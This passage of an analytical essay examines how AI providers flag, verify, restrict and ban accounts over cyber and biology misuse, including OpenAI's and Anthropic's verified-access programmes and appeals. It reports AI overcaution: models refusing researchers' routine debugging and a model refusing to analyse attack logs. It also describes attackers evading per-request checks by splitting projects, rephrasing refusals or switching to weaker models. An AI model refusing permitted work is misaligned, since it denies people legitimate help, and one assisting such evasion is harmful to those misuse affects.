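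Suppose that 1 in 10,000 innocent users, or about 1,000 people, are lookalikes whose histories nobody can tell from an attacker's. The detector flags 90% of them, the same share as for attackers, and reviewers confirm 90% of the flagged lookalikes, causing 810 wrongful bans. Reviewers also confirm 1% of the other 9,100 innocent users flagged, which brings the total to about 900 wrongful bans and lowers precision to 8%. The cap on the likelihood ratio applies to both human readers and software, so a third or fourth reviewer with the same transcript would add very little.

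New evidence can help. Suppose that after reviewers confirm a flag, the provider asks the user to document their work, and that 95% of attackers and 20% of innocent users can't.

| Stage | Attackers remaining | Innocent users remaining | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Detector alone | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Review, with 1% of innocent users wrongly confirmed | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Review, with 1,000 lookalikes among the customers | 81 | 901 | 8% |
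| The same review, followed by a request for documents | 77 | 180 | 30% |

The percentages are invented, but asking for documents should work best for people with employers or clients. A penetration tester can send a signed authorisation, which the provider can confirm with the client. A novelist may have only a rough draft to show. Asking also warns an attacker that the provider is suspicious, so it makes sense to withhold risky answers while waiting for a reply.

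A security product from Microsoft achieves much higher precision, though its task is easier. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026) describes an AI agent that investigates security incidents at Microsoft's business customers and looks for malicious activity that the existing alerts missed. The agent collects further records, such as logins and emails, then looks for evidence for and against several explanations, including routine administration. It leaves the original alerts out of this search so that they don't bias it towards finding an attack. Over 120 days, customers at 208 organisations graded 1,088 of the agent's alerts and judged 871 correct, a precision of 80.1%.

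A provider couldn't expect the same precision from account bans, because malicious cases are rarer among flagged accounts than among the incidents the agent investigates. Another system has already prioritized those incidents, and the agent raised alerts in 15% of them. If the graded alerts were typical, roughly one incident in eight contained malicious activity that earlier alerts had missed. In the 10-million-account example, fewer than one flagged account in a hundred is malicious. The agent raised false alerts in about 3% of the incidents it investigated. If it wrongly confirmed 3% of the 10,000 innocent flagged accounts and caught all 90 attackers, its precision would be only 23%.

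Benign administrative work that resembled an attack was one of the main causes of false alerts for Microsoft's customers. Precision was lowest, at 73%, for the earliest phase of an attack, when there is little context to go on. The customers graded only some of the alerts, and they can ask their own administrators what they were doing. An AI provider usually can't check a user's story so easily.

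The study does support looking for more evidence. In a test on ten complex incidents, a simpler version that judged each record separately had an average precision of 64%, while the full investigation reached 97%. The median investigation cost $2.04 in AI usage. At that price, investigating 10,090 flags would cost about $21,000, much less than 3,400 hours of staff time. But such an agent needs outside records to search, and an AI provider often has little beyond the conversations and sign-up details.

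### Milder responses

Before anyone has reviewed a flagged account, a provider can refuse a single request, run an extra check on an answer before showing it, pass the request to a less capable model, send a warning, or limit the account for a few days.

These responses need much less evidence than a ban. If a wrongful ban costs $1,000, each correct ban in the example has to prevent about $110,000 of harm to be worthwhile. If an extra check costs an innocent user $2 in lost time, checking all 10,000 innocent users costs $20,000, which is worthwhile if the checks prevent about $222 of harm per attacker.

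Because milder responses do less harm to innocent users, a provider may be tempted to use them far more widely. In *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a researcher reports refusals when debugging code, searching for papers and summarising results. A single refusal can also come at a bad time. *When guardrails go wrong* describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, tried to use a commercial model to analyse the logs of an attack on its systems. The model refused on safety grounds, so Hugging Face used an open-weight one instead. It could switch because it had the skill and equipment to run its own model, which most small businesses don't.

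When OpenAI began rerouting flagged users of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it acknowledged that identity verification might not suit everyone. It said it planned to move from account-level to request-level checks "in most cases". This would be a large improvement for innocent users. Someone who sends 1,000 harmless requests, each with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, would lose only about one answer.

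A check that scores each request separately discards most of the evidence of decomposed misuse, in which an attacker splits a project across several requests. Ten independent requests with a likelihood ratio of 2 each multiply to a ratio of about 1,000, but the check never uses a ratio above 2. If it blocks each request with a probability of 2%, an attacker who splits a project into ten requests has an 82% chance of getting all ten answered. A refusal also does little to stop the attacker, who can rephrase the request and try again.

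A provider can use an account's whole request history to decide whether to withhold the next answer, without closing the account. This avoids much of the harm to innocent users, who at worst lose answers, although someone whose long project looks suspicious may lose many.

The temporary account-wide checks that OpenAI described for GPT-5.6 in June 2026 came close to this. New risky activity could extend the checks, and activity in Codex could affect ChatGPT. OpenAI didn't say whether the extra check would read the earlier requests. If it read only the current one, it would delay each harmless-looking part but still let it through.

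Users could also retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model that didn't use the extra checks but still had OpenAI's other safeguards. This is convenient for a student in a hurry, but it may also suit an attacker. If the attacker divides a difficult project into small, easier parts, a weaker model may be good enough for most of them.

OpenAI has carried out the February plan only in part. At the end of July 2026, OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* described checks on individual requests and no longer mentioned checks on whole accounts. OpenAI may have dropped the account-level trigger, or only simplified the page. In another forum thread, *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, OpenAI staff said the company may temporarily limit access to certain models based on account activity. They declined to give details of the checks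 but said access can return once the activity stops.

In late November 2026, OpenAI still applied account-level limits to its specialised cyber models. It also blocks individual requests from customers whose data it doesn't retain. Using both checks is probably better against misuse split across several requests than switching entirely to checks on single requests would have been. OpenAI hasn't published error rates that would show how well the combination works.

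### Verified access

A request to find vulnerabilities in code could come from someone who wants to fix them or someone who wants to exploit them. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) uses this example to explain why the company wants to know who is asking. Under verified access, a provider checks people's identity or professional purpose and then restricts them less.

OpenAI's programme, now called Daybreak, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue reduces how often several general models refuse defensive work, such as analysing malware. Daybreak Red is for penetration testing and developing exploits, and includes models trained for security work. Individuals can apply only for Blue. According to OpenAI, they must be adults with a paid plan, pass an identity check and protect the account with a physical security key. OpenAI may still reject applicants who meet these requirements.

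Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers. Individuals and organisations can apply for Defense Access, but only organisations can apply for Red Team Access or Specialized Access. An individual needs government photo identification and may have to take a live selfie. A penetration testing firm that wants Red Team Access must supply evidence such as an industry accreditation or, if it is small, staff certifications and a redacted report from a recent job. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team Access decisions. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

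Approval doesn't exempt anyone from monitoring. Anthropic requires data retention by default, and the October 2026 version of its *Cyber Verification Program* says the company uses the data to look for misuse and bad actors.

Verification helps with false positives because it divides people with similar histories into groups with different base rates. The earlier example had 100,000 dual-use accounts, of which 100 were malicious. Suppose 60% of the innocent account holders verify themselves and five attackers also pass verification, perhaps with stolen accounts. The detector still has 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate in this population.

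| | Before verification | Verified | Not verified |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Innocent accounts | 99,900 | 59,940 | 39,960 |
| Malicious accounts | 100 | 5 | 95 |
| Base rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 12,000 | 1 in 420 |
| Innocent accounts flagged | 4,995 | 2,997 | 1,998 |
| Malicious accounts flagged, on average | 90 | 4.5 | 85.5 |
| Precision | 1.8% | 0.15% | 4.1% |

If the provider stops using this detector on verified accounts, it avoids 60% of the wrongful flags in the dual-use group and misses only four or five more attackers. That is well worthwhile unless those attackers are unusually dangerous. They might be, because verified users get more help from the models, which also makes their accounts worth stealing. The provider should keep monitoring verified accounts for attempts to attack systems outside the approved work, which are strong evidence even when the provider knows the user is a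 tester whose job explains requests about breaking into networks.

Once a verification programme begins, people who don't verify themselves look somewhat more suspicious, even though they have done nothing different. In the example, an unverified account is 2.4 times as likely to belong to an attacker as a dual-use account was before the programme, but about 419 out of 420 unverified accounts are still innocent. A provider that treated a lack of verification as a sign of guilt would mostly punish students, hobbyists and people who don't want to share their passports.

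The 60% is also much higher than a new programme could expect. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced in April that the company's programme was growing to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, while millions of people work in cybersecurity. If only 5% of the innocent people in the example verified themselves and no attackers did, the base rate among the rest would rise from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 950. Verification would help the people who joined, but a flag on anyone else would be almost as likely to be false as before.

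### Who can't get verified?

Both cyber programmes limit independent professionals. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several vulnerabilities into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard access and 2.0% with Blue, while the specialised model available through Red completed 95.0%. The test focuses on requests that Blue was not designed for, so it understates how much Blue helps with ordinary defensive work. But a freelance penetration tester may need to make these requests and can't apply for Red as an individual.

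Providers can restrict their newest models further. Astra is the first model that OpenAI rated as having critical cyber capabilities. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reports that only a limited group of testers would get Astra's full power. In November, Blue users still had the standard safeguards on Astra.

Biologists without a suitable institutional account face a similar problem. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a self-described immunology PhD student in the US says that registering didn't help because they counted as an individual researcher, with a personal account that their department paid for. Nobody has verified this story, but OpenAI says it limits biological access to eligible researchers at approved organisations. Location can matter too, since Daybreak isn't available in every region. Neither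 company's cyber programme helps a novelist with questions about poison, and Anthropic's programme changes only the cyber safeguards.

Privacy is another reason to decline verification, which links a person's legal identity to a record of their most sensitive questions. Anthropic's retention rule may also conflict with a tester's promise that no third party will store details of a client's weaknesses. Anthropic's exemptions from retention and its planned customer-held storage are for organisations, so they don't help someone who works alone.

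### The verification failure of August 2026

In August 2026, some people OpenAI had approved lost their Daybreak Blue access. OpenAI says it corrected a technical issue in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual accounts, and it apologised for "our error". It's unclear from the statement whether the fault had let in people who didn't qualify or had damaged the records of people who did. OpenAI hasn't published how many people were affected.

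OpenAI emailed people instructions to apply again, but didn't promise to restore their access. One user in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* had been approved for more than a month. Support confirmed the fault and told the user to reapply, but the user was then found ineligible. Support said it couldn't restore the old result or change the new one. According to OpenAI's troubleshooting page on 20 August, users couldn't retry or appeal verification, and support couldn't give further details about why they got a particular result.

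These users kept their ordinary accounts, so they lost much less than a banned user would. The failure matters for account-level flags because verification changes how a provider should read a history. In the example, a researcher who loses verified status moves from a group where 1 account in 12,000 is malicious to one where 1 in 420 is. An automated system that used these base rates would treat the researcher as 28 times as likely to be an attacker because of the provider's fault. A provider should therefore record why someone lost verification, and should not count the loss as evidence if the provider caused it.

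By November, OpenAI had begun letting some people whose verification failed try again if the system offered another attempt, though support still couldn't override or explain a refusal. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, one applicant asked OpenAI only to check whether it had correctly recorded the result from Persona, its identity-check service. The applicant says support kept answering that appeals were unavailable. A provider should let applicants find out whether their result was recorded correctly, even if refusing appeals is defensible.

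### Smaller mistakes that are easier to undo

A provider can reduce the damage from a wrongful flag by restricting one person instead of a whole organisation. If one of the 1,000 students who use a study app is an attacker, cutting off the app locks out 999 innocent students. OpenAI's safety identifiers can prevent this by distinguishing between an app's individual users.

The developer who runs an app supplies its users' identifiers. OpenAI recommends that developers scramble email addresses or internal names into a code, so that it can recognise returning users without learning who they are. It also asks developers to stop blocked people from opening new accounts, since an attacker could use a new identifier to get around the block. This makes a mistaken block hard to escape, and OpenAI can't currently unblock an identifier. A student blocked by mistake therefore has less chance of regaining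 access than an organisation that loses access for seven days. Providers that block individual users should also be able to unblock them.

Good targeting also requires care with administrative limits. Anthropic's Red Team Access allows up to 75 users. If an organisation that uses Anthropic's developer console exceeds its limit, every workspace loses this access until the number comes down. That is easy to fix, but one careless administrator can interrupt the work of 75 security testers.

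When a provider bans someone, the notice should identify the rule, the type of activity and roughly when it happened. A penetration tester banned for "cyber abuse" would not know which job to explain, but could send the right contract if the notice mentioned attempts to get past a particular company's login page between 3 and 10 May. The provider can describe the activity without revealing how the detector scored it. It has a legitimate reason to keep its thresholds secret, since attackers who knew them could stay just below them.

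In a September email, Anthropic's safeguards team invited approved security professionals to report suspected false positives through a form, and said that staff would review the particular block (Anthropic, 2026). A single block is easier to judge correctly than a general plea to restore an account, because the user and the reviewer are discussing the same request.

Banned users should also be able to download their conversations for a limited time. A novelist could then recover chapters, or a student could recover notes, and either could use the conversations in an appeal. The provider could leave out answers it considers dangerous. An attacker would recover some work, but probably not much, because they have already seen the answers and may have copied them.

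Someone other than the person who approved the ban should decide the appeal, and should be free to reverse the ban. A second reviewer adds little if they receive only the same request history and a note that a colleague found it suspicious. The reviewer should see the user's explanation and documents before reading the first reviewer's conclusion, and should be able to check facts with an employer or client if the user agrees.

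Suppose the provider has banned 81 attackers and 100 innocent people after the first review. If 80% of the innocent people appeal and three quarters of those appeals succeed, 60 innocent people get their accounts back. If half the attackers appeal and a tenth of those appeals succeed, about four attackers do too. The appeals raise the precision of the remaining bans from 45% to 66%. At an hour per appeal, they take about 120 hours, compared with 3,400 for the first review.

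Appeals take little staff time because the provider rechecks only the bans that users contest, but for the same reason they can't replace the first review. If only 20% of the innocent people appeal, 15 get their accounts back and precision reaches just 48%. A provider could encourage more of them to appeal by putting a short appeal form in the ban notice and accepting appeals from people who can no longer log in.

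Outside reviewers would judge appeals more independently than the provider's own staff, who may be reluctant to admit a mistake or to take responsibility for restoring an attacker's account. But outside reviewers would have to read private conversations, which in biology or security might include dangerous instructions or a client's secrets. One compromise is to let users choose an outside review after an internal one fails, and to use a small group of reviewers who have a duty of confidentiality and know what people in the user's field, such as virology, normally ask.
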